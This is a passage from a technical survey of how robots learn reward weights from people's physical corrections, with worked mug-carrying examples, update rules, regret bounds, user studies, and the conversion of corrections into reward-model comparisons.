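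These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues' worst results came from leaving out bad options that the person had rejected, and Jonnavittula and Losey's came from including good options that the person couldn't reach. A larger set isn't enough to prevent mistakes. In the coffee example, the robot's set contains both of the person's real options, and the robot still learns the reverse of what they want. This suggests that the set for a push should include weaker, shorter and clumsier pushes than the one the person made, and leave out any that the person isn't strong enough to make. The evidence for this is indirect, because both teams tested demonstrations, not pushes.

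Records of earlier corrections could narrow the set further. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) observes that human corrections move a robot's joints together, and extracts a few main directions of movement from them. The method uses these directions to limit what the robot tries during its own practice. A designer could also use them as the choice set for a push, in place of "every possible displacement", though they wouldn't show how far a particular person can push.

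## How reward weights are updated from a correction

Once a robot has worked out from a push how its planned path should bend, it can compare the bent path with the original. The difference shows which reward weights to change, and the robot has to change them before it finishes carrying the object. Losey and colleagues use a rule that takes one line of arithmetic, which the same team had derived for pushes on a robot arm in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017). They derive it by simplifying a much harder problem, and each simplification gives up something the robot could otherwise have done.

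### The objective as a hidden variable

The person knows the right reward weights, written θ, but the robot doesn't, so Losey and colleagues treat θ as a part of the state that the robot can't observe. The robot holds a belief about θ, meaning a probability for each possible set of weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule, treating each push from the person as an observation. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. If the robot knew θ, it would face an ordinary planning problem and wouldn't need corrections.

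How the belief shifts depends on how probable each push is under each θ. An engineer who treats pushes as disturbances in effect assumes that each push is equally probable under every θ, so the belief never changes. Losey and colleagues instead use the Boltzmann model, in which people tend to make pushes that lead to high reward.

Pushes are unusual observations because they also move the arm and require effort from the person. A robot that solved the POMDP exactly would account for future pushes when planning, and might try a slightly lower path to see whether the person objected. But an exact solution isn't feasible for a real arm. For a seven-joint arm, the state contains seven positions, seven speeds, and one number for each reward weight. Losey and colleagues note that solvers couldn't find exact solutions within a second even on a toy problem with four state variables.

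They make three simplifications:

- The robot plans as if it will learn θ at the next time step. It then has no reason to test the person's preferences, and it never counts on being pushed. This approximation is known as QMDP.
- The robot keeps only its single most probable guess at θ, so it no longer tracks how unsure it is.
- The robot works with whole paths. It plans the best path under its current weights, follows it with impedance control, and judges a push by the bent path it stands for, which avoids computing a value function.

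### Deriving the rule

The total reward of a path ξ is θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along the path. Under the approximate choice model for pushes, the log-probability of the person's path ξ_h, given the robot's plan ξ_r, is the difference between the two rewards minus an effort penalty. Losey and colleagues add a prior, a normal distribution centred on the robot's initial weights θ₀ with variance η. The most probable weights are then those that maximise

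θ · Σ [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2η

where the sum runs over all pushes so far. The effort penalty has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. The first term favours weights that score the person's paths far above the robot's, and the second keeps the weights close to where they started. Setting the gradient to zero gives a formula that the robot can apply one push at a time:

θ_new = θ_old + η [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

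If a feature has a higher value on the person's path than on the robot's, its weight goes up. The variance η is also the step size, so a large η suits a designer who has little trust in the initial weights.

With this approximation, the size of an update depends only on the difference in features, so a tenth identical push moves the weights as far as the first did. Exact Bayesian updating would change the weights little after a push that they already made likely. Under the approximation, the weights stop growing only because the robot replans after each update and the person stops pushing once the path suits them.

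### One update on the mug

Suppose the robot gives height no weight at first and plans to carry the mug through five waypoints, all at 40 centimetres. The person presses the middle one down to 25, and the velocity norm bends the path to 40, 32.5, 25, 32.5 and 40. To keep the numbers simple, let the feature be "lowness", the distance below 40 centimetres in units of 15 centimetres. Its total is 0 along the plan and 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 along the bent path. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on lowness becomes

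0 + 0.1 × (2 − 0) = 0.2

The robot now replans from start to goal. Suppose its reward also includes a fixed penalty for bending the path, equal to 0.2 times the sum of squared differences between the lowness of neighbouring waypoints. The best path under the new weight then has heights of 40, 28.75, 25, 28.75 and 40. It is lower than the bent path on both sides of the pushed point because the robot now looks for low paths instead of copying the shape of the push.

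If the person's preferred height is 10 centimetres, they press down again by the same amount.

| | Weight on lowness | Planned heights (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 0 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| After the first push | 0.2 | 40, 28.75, 25, 28.75, 40 |
| After the second push | 0.4 | 40, 17.5, 10, 17.5, 40 |

With a step size of 0.2, the first push would have lowered the mug to 10 centimetres, and a person who wanted 25 would have had to lift it again. On a real arm, the robot repeats the cycle at every time step during a push, so one shove produces a series of small updates. The rule also changes the weight of every other feature the push happened to affect, such as the mug's tilt, so Losey and colleagues tested a variant that updates one feature at a time.

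### The same rule in coactive learning

The same update had already appeared in research on web search. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The user would presumably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though this is unlikely to be the best possible ranking. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) call such exchanges coactive learning in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In each round, the system receives a context, such as a query, and proposes the object that scores highest under its current weights. The user returns an object they like better. The user can't search through every possibility and the system has to learn the user's preferences, so neither could find the best object alone.

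Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero. After each round, it adds the features of the user's object to the weights and subtracts the features of its own object. This is the robot's rule with a step size of 1. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) had already presented the algorithm, and Jain and colleagues later applied it to robot arms. They use a correction to improve the next attempt at a task, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues use it to change the carrying motion in progress.

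Coactive learning adds a guarantee about how well the rule performs over many rounds. Let U be the user's private score, y the system's proposal, ȳ the user's improvement and y* the best possible object. The system's regret in a round is U(y*) − U(y), the amount by which its proposal falls short of the best. Feedback is α-informative if

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α [U(y*) − U(y)] − ε

where α, above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of the gap the user must close and ε is the slack. If U is a weighted sum of features with true weights w*, then over T rounds

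average regret ≤ (average ε) / α + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the greatest length a feature vector can have. When the user always closes the required fraction, the first term vanishes and the average regret shrinks towards zero. The algorithm doesn't need to know α.

The proof shows why slight improvements are enough. The system always proposes the object that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's object can't score higher. The update therefore never points in the same direction as the current weights, which keeps their length to at most 2R√T after T rounds. Each improvement also moves the weights towards the user's true weights by an amount that matches the utility gained. This limits the user's total improvement over T rounds to 2R‖w*‖√T, so the average improvement per round has to shrink. If the user always closes a third of the gap, the average gap is at most three times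 the average improvement, so it has to shrink too.

### What the bound does not cover

A proposal can fall short of the best by at most 2R‖w*‖, so the bound is informative only after more than 1/α² rounds. That is 9 rounds if the user closes a third of the gap each time and 100 if they close a tenth. Guaranteeing an average shortfall below a tenth of the maximum takes 900 rounds in the first case. Jain and colleagues' users were satisfied after about five pieces of feedback per task, which the bound can't explain. They probably succeeded so quickly because the tasks were much easier than the worst case.

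In *Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) construct a worst-case problem in which every round involves a feature that appears in no other round, so nothing the system learns carries over. No algorithm's average regret can shrink faster than 1/√T on this problem, even if the user always returns the best object. By contrast, a robot that carries mugs over the same table all day can reuse what it learns from each correction.

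Slack is a bigger concern in practice. A person adds slack by leaving a mediocre path uncorrected when a better one was possible, or by pushing the path in a way that makes it worse. If the slack doesn't average out to zero, the regret bound levels off above zero, and at a higher value when α is small. Occasional bad corrections are tolerable as long as the feedback is informative on average. Jain and colleagues extend this result to their robot arms.

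Shivaswamy and Joachims checked how often real behaviour meets the basic requirement that the user's object be better than the system's. They used records of 16 students answering ten questions with Google, and moved every clicked result to the top of the original list. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10% and equal for the rest, according to five assessors' relevance judgements. Clicks remained informative even when students unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

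They also simulated search engine users with a public Yahoo dataset. Feedback that had to close only a tenth of the gap led to higher regret than perfect feedback, but the increase was much smaller than the factor of ten in the bound. This was partly because many improvements far exceeded the minimum. When the simulated users followed relevance ratings that no weighted sum could reproduce exactly, regret settled above zero, as the theory predicts.

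The guarantee also depends on U being a weighted sum of features that the system can measure. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) covers several kinds of correction with one general algorithm. Its general analysis gives coactive learning a bound that doesn't shrink as rounds go by, and it recovers the 1/√T rate only by using the linear form of the score.

Two further gaps matter for robots. The proof assumes that the system proposes the best object under its current weights, but a motion planner usually finds a path that is only better than its close neighbours. The bound also limits only an average, so individual paths can be very bad, especially early on. For example, a robot could spill coffee on a laptop the first time it carries a cup and still satisfy the bound.

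### What the simplifications cost in simulation

Losey and colleagues compared the fast rule with a fuller solution in a two-dimensional simulation, where a point robot carried a cup to a table. The robot initially optimized only for path length, so it moved in a straight line, but the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. The fuller solution tracked the probability of every possible value of θ, which was practical only because the researchers allowed just two values, 0 and 1. The robot started with a 10% probability on the correct value, 1.

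When the simulated person chose pushes according to the Boltzmann model, normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast rule, about 13% higher. The fuller solution also had lower regret when the person guided the robot back to their preferred path whenever it strayed too far. In that test, both methods had far lower regret than impedance control without learning, and Losey and colleagues call the difference between the two learning methods negligible by comparison.

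This is a narrow test of the simplifications. The fuller solution is itself the QMDP approximation, so the comparison can't show what the robot loses by never testing the person's preferences. The fuller solution also had only one wrong value to rule out. A belief over many features might give it a larger advantage, or might be too slow to compute.

A second simulation compared learning with deforming, in which the robot adopts the bent path as its new plan without changing its weights. The simulated person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. Deforming fixed the path one stretch at a time, and the person made at least seven corrections. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, and the person used less effort in total. Both robots bent the path in the same way after a push, so the reduction in corrections and effort came from updating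 the weights and replanning.

### Learning against impedance control with people

In the cup-carrying study, ten people corrected a robot arm on three tasks. In the first, the robot tilted the cup, and participants had to keep it upright. In the second, it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third, it carried the cup over a laptop. The robot's reward had one feature for path length and one for the task at hand, and only the task feature had the wrong weight. The participants were five men and five women aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community. They first practised keeping a cup away from their own body, then attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with the impedance robot. The researchers varied which robot came first.

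Besides reducing effort and contact time, learning brought the cup's motion significantly closer to the ideal path. All three differences had p-values below 0.0001. Participants also rated each robot on a seven-point scale, on which higher is better:

| What participants rated | Impedance | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correcting | 1.25 | 5.10 |
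| The robot worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance. One participant said that after a hard push the learning robot "would seem to fall into another mode". People can at least learn what to expect from a robot that returns to the same path every time, even if it may be annoying. Participants did slightly better on their second attempt with the impedance robot and no better with the learning robot, which Losey and colleagues take as a hint that impedance control is easier to get used to.

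The ratings and the savings in effort are large, but the baseline was weak because the impedance robot never revised its faulty plan. The study shows that the rule can learn one wrong weight quickly enough to help during a 15-second task. It doesn't show that the rule is better than other ways of learning, since the only comparison with deforming was in simulation. The 2017 and 2021 papers are also slightly inconsistent, since they report identical statistics but the first describes bending paths with an acceleration-based norm and the second with the velocity norm.

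### Several corrections in a row

The update rule adds up feature differences because it assumes each push is separate evidence about θ. This assumption fails when a person can't fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk et al., 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person wants the bag on a dry patch to the left and doesn't want it squeezed or stretched, but can only push one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm left squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm left then restores its shape.

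Suppose each push raises a "towards the dry patch" feature by 1. The first push also lowers a "bag in shape" feature by 1, and the second raises it by 1. If both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the first push changes the weights to 0.1 and −0.1, so the robot replans as though a misshapen bag were desirable. The second push changes them to 0.2 and 0. The robot has learned where to put the bag but nothing about its shape, even though the person used the second push to restore that shape.

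If the robot waits until the end and compares only the final path with the original, it can't use the corrections during the current task. The final path may also still be flawed. Since the person has to keep switching between arms, the bag may be carried well on one stretch of the path and too close to an obstacle on another.

Li and colleagues score the sequence as a whole. After K corrections, the score for a candidate θ is

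D(θ) = Σ δᴷ⁻ⁱ R(ξᵢ; θ) − λ Σ ‖aᵢ‖²

where ξᵢ is the path after correction i, aᵢ is the force of that correction and λ is the weight on effort. The factor δ makes earlier paths count for less. Intermediate paths count because people avoid corrections that would wreck the task on the way to fixing it, such as crushing the groceries to reach the right spot sooner.

A high score isn't enough to make a candidate likely, since some reward functions give high scores to almost any sequence. Li and colleagues therefore compare D(θ) with D*(θ), the best score that any sequence of K corrections could have achieved under the same θ:

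P(corrections | θ) ≈ exp( D(θ) − D*(θ) )

Suppose the person's pushes score 7 if they care about the bag's shape, where the best possible score is 8. If they don't care, the same pushes score 9, but heading for the dry patch more directly could have scored 12. Starting from even odds, the robot compares the shortfalls, 1 and 3, and becomes 88% sure that the person cares about the shape. Comparing the raw scores, 7 and 9, would have made it 88% sure of the opposite. The brief squeeze hardly counts against the correct answer, because even the best sequence of one-arm pushes would have included it.

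Finding D* is slow because the best sequence depends on both the timing and the force of each push. The researchers sample sets of times at random, optimise the forces for each set and keep the best result. They do this in advance for a list of candidate reward functions, so during the task the robot only has to score the person's actual pushes and look up the stored values.

The sequence model was tested against one version that treated corrections as independent and another that used only the final path. In a browser simulation, 15 people steered point robots with the arrow keys. The sequence model was the most accurate with one robot and with a team of two. The final-path version worked about as well with one robot, where people could correct the path almost completely, but much worse with two.

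Nine people then corrected two real arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to pick the right reward function from three candidates, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The sequence model was right in 82% of cases, the final-path version in 53% and the independent version in 31%. With the independent version, the probability of the correct answer sometimes started high, and additional corrections then lowered it.

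Accuracy varied widely between participants. The researchers had also told them which reward to teach and chosen a task that no single push could fix. The result is good evidence that assuming independence can fail badly on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show how often such tasks arise. The sequence model also needs a short list of candidate reward functions that includes the right one, whereas the simple update rule can reach any combination of weights. The stored values of D* depend on the robot's initial path, so changing that path requires repeating the slow computation.

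## Corrections that are noisy or that the robot's features cannot explain

Adding up feature differences works only if the person meant every change their push made and the robot has a feature for what they care about. Someone who lowers a mug may tilt it by accident, and the robot then gives less weight to keeping it upright. Or they may push the arm aside because it is passing over their laptop, when the robot measures only height and tilt. If the mug also drops a little during that push, the robot changes the weight it gives to height, which the person had no complaint about. Pushing more carefully would prevent the accidental tilt, but the robot can't learn to avoid the laptop without a feature for it.

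### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues limit the effect of accidental changes by assuming that the person is trying to change only one feature at any moment. The person can still fix the height in one time step and the tilt in the next.

The robot has to work out which feature the person meant. Suppose it raised the weight on feature i slightly and replanned. Its best path would change, and so would that path's features, in some direction Jᵢ. A perfect correction aimed at feature i would change the features in the same direction. If the push actually changed them by ΔΦ, then

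P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp( |Jᵢ · ΔΦ| )

and the robot picks the feature with the highest probability. Computing Jᵢ during a push is difficult, so Losey and colleagues assume that raising one weight mostly changes the matching feature. The rule then becomes very simple: find the feature that changed most, update its weight and leave the others alone. They scale all features to have the same sensitivity, since otherwise the choice would depend on the units.

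In the earlier mug example, a push raised the path's total "lowness" by 2, so with a step size of 0.1, the weight on lowness rose from 0 to 0.2. Suppose the robot also has an "uprightness" feature, correctly weighted at 0.5, and the push accidentally reduces the path's total uprightness by 0.8.

| | Weight on lowness | Weight on uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | 0.5 |
| After updating every feature | 0.2 | 0.42 |
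| After updating only the largest change | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With the full update, the person may have to twist the mug upright later to restore an uprightness weight that was correct before the push. The single-feature rule avoids this, but only because the intended change was larger than the accidental one. If the push had raised lowness by 0.6 and reduced uprightness by 0.8, the robot would have changed only the uprightness weight.

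Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation in which a point robot carried coffee to a table. The simulated person wanted the cup lower and didn't care how close it came to their body. The rules performed identically when the person's corrections were perfect. The researchers then added random errors that tended to pull the cup towards the person. With these errors, the person corrected the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and during 3.56 when it updated one. The robot that updated every weight first learned a false preference about distance from the person, who then had to undo it. The test favoured the single-feature rule because only one weight was wrong.

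In a study, 12 people corrected a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. In one task the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, two weights were wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high and at the wrong angle. Everyone worked with both rules, and the researchers told them which one the robot was using and how the two differed.

| Single-feature rule compared with the full update | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
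|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Cup height on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and contact time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The single-feature rule helped most when two weights were wrong, even though each update ignores one of them. With the full update, people accidentally taught the robot something false while fixing a fault, and then had to correct that too. The single-feature rule did worse on height when height was the only problem, which Losey and colleagues call surprising. This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot discarded the information about height.

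Participants thought the single-feature rule made more accurate updates and needed less undoing, but they didn't feel more successful at teaching the task. The robot had only two adjustable weights, and changing one per time step could be slow if ten weights were wrong.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

Both rules keep only a single guess at the weights, so a weight learned from one clumsy push looks the same as one learned from twenty consistent pushes. *Including Uncertainty When Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) proposed using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter treats each correction as a noisy measurement of the person's preferences and tracks both an estimate of the weights and how uncertain that estimate is.

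The simplest Kalman filter estimates one weight, with variance P, from measurements with noise variance R. Each new measurement moves the estimate a fraction P / (P + R) of the way towards the measured value, and the filter then reduces P. If P starts at 1 and R stays at 1, the first correction moves the estimate half of the way, the second a third, and the tenth one eleventh. A late mistake therefore does less harm than under the basic update rule.

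The robot can also use its uncertainty to decide what to do. Losey and O'Malley give the example of a robot that is unsure how close to a table the person wants a cup to be. While the person can still correct it, the robot can choose a path that prompts an informative correction. Once the corrections stop, it can avoid the table entirely. They report that the robot learns faster when it keeps track of its uncertainty and uses it. Avoiding the table may be a poor choice, though, if the person would have liked the cup close to it. A filter of this kind averages out random errors but not consistent ones, such as always pulling the cup towards one's body.

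In the simple one-weight filter, the variance shrinks by the same amount whatever the measurement is. If a robot has features only for height and tilt, ten pushes meant to protect a laptop would make it as confident in its weights as ten pushes meant to correct its height.

### Detecting a push that no feature explains

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, object that methods like this infer which hypothesis about the reward is right without checking whether any of them is. They instead estimate the rationality coefficient β, which designers usually fix in advance. A high β fits the data if some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible; otherwise only a low β fits. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing about the reward from the push.

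Estimating β and the weights together takes too long during a push, so Bobu and colleagues measure how much of the person's effort the known features leave unexplained. Let u be the push and u* the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way. Then

β̂ = k / ( 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the weight on effort.

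Suppose a robot measures only height, pushes are two-dimensional, and λ = 0.01. A person who wants the mug lower pushes down with 15 newtons and accidentally pushes sideways with 3. The weakest push with the same effect on height is 15 newtons straight down, so the squared forces differ by 9 and β̂ is about 11. Another person, who wants the mug away from a laptop, pushes sideways with 12 newtons and accidentally pushes down with 9. The weakest push with the same effect on height is then 9 newtons straight down, so the squared forces differ by 144 and β̂ is about 0.7.

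These values depend on λ, so the robot needs examples to learn what counts as low. The researchers asked 12 people to make single corrections to a named feature: the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They calculated β̂ as if the robot did or didn't have that feature, and it was significantly higher when the robot had it (p = 0.0017). Pushes about a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot using the basic update rule would have learned from those pushes.

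Using these examples and the observed change in features, the robot calculates w, the probability that its features can explain a new push. It then scales the update:

θ_new = θ_old + η · w · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

When w is 1, this is the ordinary rule. When w is 0.1, a push that would have raised a weight by 0.2 raises it by 0.02.

Twelve people then tested the method on an arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When it lacked the feature, scaling the update led to significantly lower regret than always learning in full (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning. When it had the feature, regret didn't differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.9991). The check therefore did little harm in these tasks. It kept the robot from learning false lessons, but a robot with no feature for the cup's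 angle still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

A low β̂ can also be misleading because it can come from either a missing feature or a wrong model of how people choose. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two, so a robot might ignore an unsteady person whose request it could have understood.

A high confidence estimate can also be wrong, as they found with full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm while keeping a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. From one starting position, its confidence was correctly low. From another, some people's paths also stayed away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for. From one such path, it inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Giving the robot more features would make this kind of mistake more likely, because some combination of them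 might fit almost any single correction. Only a larger and more varied set of corrections would reveal the problem.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for feature traces when the estimate β̂ falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from different heights.

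Along each trace, the missing feature should steadily decrease. A neural network learns to assign each state a value between 0 and 1, using the Bradley-Terry model with feature values in place of rewards. Every pair of states in a trace becomes a training example, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, provides 741 pairs. These pairs don't compare states from different traces, so Bobu and colleagues also train the network to give all the starting states similar values, and likewise all the final states. The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of 0, then updates that weight using the earlier push it couldn't explain.

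The alternative is deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network on full demonstrations to predict the whole reward. But in a good demonstration the robot never passes above the laptop, and the demonstration reflects all of the person's preferences at once. A trace includes bad states as well as good ones, and it varies the feature that the person wants to teach.

An expert user provided data for both methods on a seven-jointed arm. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature: distance from a laptop, distance from the table, or a measure of personal space around the user. The researchers compared the learned rewards with the true ones at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach. Feature traces gave more accurate rewards for every amount of data tested, although demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states. With ten traces or ten demonstrations, the rewards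 learned from traces also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

Because of the pandemic, the user study ran in a simulator, where 12 people dragged a virtual arm with a cursor. After practising on another feature, each person gave ten traces for each of the three missing features. The features learned from these traces were far more accurate than untrained networks and not significantly less accurate than those learned from an expert's traces (p = 0.0964), though Bobu and colleagues still expect non-experts to do somewhat worse. Rewards built from the participants' features were also more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the participants did only part of the teaching.

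This method takes much more of the person's time than a push does, since they have to stop the task and provide perhaps ten traces. They also need to know which feature is missing and how to vary it. All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away because it makes them uncomfortable may not know where "comfort" is high or low. If the robot wrongly attributes the push to a feature it already has, it never asks for traces.

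Kaufmann and colleagues note that feature traces are useful only alongside another kind of feedback. Traces show where a feature is strong or weak, but not how much the person cares about it compared with everything else. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches each feature with traces, then gives demonstrations to show how to combine them.

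The networks can also learn the wrong pattern. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on positions and orientations together because of accidental correlations between them, so they reported results using only one or the other. A similar problem arises if a cup always stands next to the laptop, because every trace that moves away from one also moves away from the other.

### Moving the objects instead of the arm

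Ngui and colleagues' environment edits can distinguish a correction about the cup from one about the laptop, because the person can move one and leave the other in place. The motion features stay constant, so they can't explain the edit. The edit is still ambiguous, because moving the laptop changes its distance from the cup and the table edge as well as from the arm.

Ngui and colleagues turn such edits into feature traces. In an environment trace, the laptop moves away from the arm's path, instead of the arm moving away from the laptop as in an ordinary trace. Their system uses extended reality, so people can put a virtual robot in bad positions without damaging anything. People can also change an object's properties, for example by replacing a full cup with an empty one, which they can't do by pushing the arm.

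The original feature network receives the robot's state and the objects' positions, but not their types. Ngui and colleagues add each object's type and properties, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot, and try two designs. Their relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving a laptop 20 centimetres to the left then has the same effect as moving the hand 20 centimetres to the right, so the model can learn from either kind of trace. Their graph models also represent relations between objects, such as an open cup standing beside a laptop.

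The researchers tested the models on three preferences, with five random seeds for each number of traces. They measured the error in the learned feature, how well it ranked positions from low to high, and how well it identified high-cost areas.

When the robot only had to avoid a laptop, all the models learned the feature from arm traces, although one graph model needed more data. With environment traces, only the relational model learned roughly the same feature as it had from arm traces. The graph models marked too large an area as bad, and the original network lacked the information it needed. In the second test, with the harmless cup, the relational model was again the one that learned from environment traces that the laptop was the problem.

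In the third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers gave equal numbers of arm traces with an open cup and with a closed cup, and labelled the closed-cup traces as showing no preference. The original network learned the same feature for both cups because it couldn't tell them apart. The graph models had almost no error for the closed cup. The comparison is evidence for including object properties in the model, but not for environment edits, since the researchers moved only the arm.

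Environment edits can't show that the person wants the robot to move more slowly or hold its elbow differently, because they don't change the robot's motion. Ngui and colleagues therefore recommend using them alongside corrections to the arm. Designers still have to specify by hand which object properties the robot knows about. If they leave out whether a cup is full, swapping a full cup for an empty one won't teach the robot anything. The current method also learns only the feature, not its weight. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could reveal the weight by moving an object just far enough to make the robot's path acceptable, but they leave this for future work.

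## How a correction becomes a comparison for a reward model

The methods described so far need someone to program or teach a feature for whatever the person cares about. A neural network can avoid this by scoring the robot's states directly. It has too many parameters to learn from a single push, but RLHF already has a standard way to train such networks on comparisons between segments. A correction supplies such a comparison without anyone having to ask for one.

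### From a stored correction to a trained policy

The conversion has four steps:

1. Store the original and the corrected segment, both starting from the same state and lasting the same number of steps.
2. Label the corrected segment as preferred.
3. Train a reward model to give the corrected segment the higher total score.
4. Run reinforcement learning with the reward model in place of a hand-written reward.

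In the third step, the reward model scores every state and action, and R̂(ξ) is the total over a segment. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two totals into P, the probability that the person prefers the corrected segment ξ_c to the original ξ_o. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all stored pairs:

L = −Σ log P(ξ_c ≻ ξ_o)

Suppose β = 1 and an untrained network gives both segments a total of 0.5. Then P is 50%, and the pair's loss is 0.69. A gradient step moves each of the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises the corrected segment's total relative to the original's. If the totals become 0.7 and 0.3, P rises to 60% and the loss falls to 0.51. A pair's influence on the step is proportional to 1 − P, so a pair with P at 95% has a tenth of the influence of a pair at 50%.

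When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the step for one pair (with β = 1) is

θ_new = θ_old + η (1 − P) [Φ(ξ_c) − Φ(ξ_o)]

This is Losey and colleagues' rule for pushes with an extra factor of 1 − P. In the mug example, where a push raised the path's lowness by 2 and the step size was 0.1, the first push now raises the weight on lowness from 0 to 0.1. Once the weight reaches 1, the same push adds only about 0.02, whereas the simpler rule would still add 0.2.

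In the fourth step, the agent acts, the reward model scores each action, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Metz and colleagues use a small piece of software to replace the simulator's reward with the model's prediction. Training one of their simulated walking robots typically takes a million or more simulation steps, so this approach is much easier in a simulator than on a robot arm next to a person.

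### What the pair keeps and leaves out

In an ordinary comparison, two randomly chosen paths may differ in starting position, speed, height and nearby objects, and the person's choice could depend on any of these. The two paths in a correction pair start from the same situation. Wherever they coincide, their scores cancel and have no effect on training. If the push changes the mug's path from a constant 40 centimetres to 40, 32.5, 25, 32.5 and 40, a reward model that scores only positions learns only from the three middle waypoints.

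This focuses the evidence on the fault, but if both paths end at the table, the pair doesn't teach the model to reward reaching it. An agent trained on that reward might hold the mug at a good height and never deliver it. Information about the rest of the task has to come from another source, such as demonstrations or a fixed goal.

The label doesn't show how much better the new segment is. A shove that moves the path 30 centimetres and a nudge that moves it 2 centimetres get the same label. The network can measure the distance between the original and corrected paths, but the label doesn't show that the person minded the first fault more. The pair also leaves out how hard the person pushed and whether they were preventing a spill or tidying up an acceptable path. A designer could give urgent corrections more weight in the loss, but would have to decide how much. Some methods use the timing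 of an intervention to build extra pairs from the behaviour that came before it.

The pair also doesn't record who was in control at each step. If the person lets go halfway through a segment, the label credits the robot's later actions as much as the person's.

Pairs cut from the same correction aren't independent samples. Ten overlapping segments from one push all repeat the same judgement, but each one adds a separate term to the loss. If the person pushed the wrong way, that one mistake gets ten times the weight in training.

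### What a reward model can learn by mistake

In an ordinary comparison, the agent produces both segments and either can be preferred. In a correction pair, the person's segment is always marked as preferred, so anything that distinguishes human control from the robot's own motion predicts the label. This could be a slight tremor, a pause at the moment of takeover or the uneven speed of a joystick. A reward model that recognises only these signs could reach as low a loss as one that has learned to favour keeping mugs low. Reinforcement learning with the first model would train the agent to move like a person using a joystick, whether or not this improved the result.

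Testing the model on corrections left out of training wouldn't reveal the error, because the person's segment is preferred in those pairs too. A better test would include pairs in which both segments come from the person or both come from the agent.

Unequal lengths can cause a similar problem. People often correct slowly, so the corrected segment might have 60 steps and the original 50. Adding 0.1 to the score of every state would then raise the corrected segment's total by 6 and the original's by 5, which lowers the loss. The model can therefore improve its fit by rewarding longer segments, and an agent trained on it would learn to take more steps than it needs. To avoid this, the two segments should have the same number of steps.

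Where the segment ends also matters. Suppose someone slows the arm down to prevent a collision four seconds later, but the stored segments last two seconds. Neither segment contains the collision, so the model learns only that the slower one was better. Longer segments would help, but only if a simulator can show what would have happened under the original plan.

### Generating worse alternatives

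A few corrections provide very few pairs for a neural network. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, produce more by distorting the person's own path:

ξ̂ = ξ + Mλ

Here λ is a list of random numbers, one for each waypoint, and M is a matrix that spreads each disturbance smoothly over the neighbouring waypoints. This is similar to bending a path in response to a push, except that the push is random. Mehta and Losey label every distorted path as worse than the one the person gave.

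Each correction contributes two terms to the loss:

L_C = −Σ [ log P(ξ_c ≻ ξ_o) + average of log P(ξ_c ≻ ξ̂_c) ]

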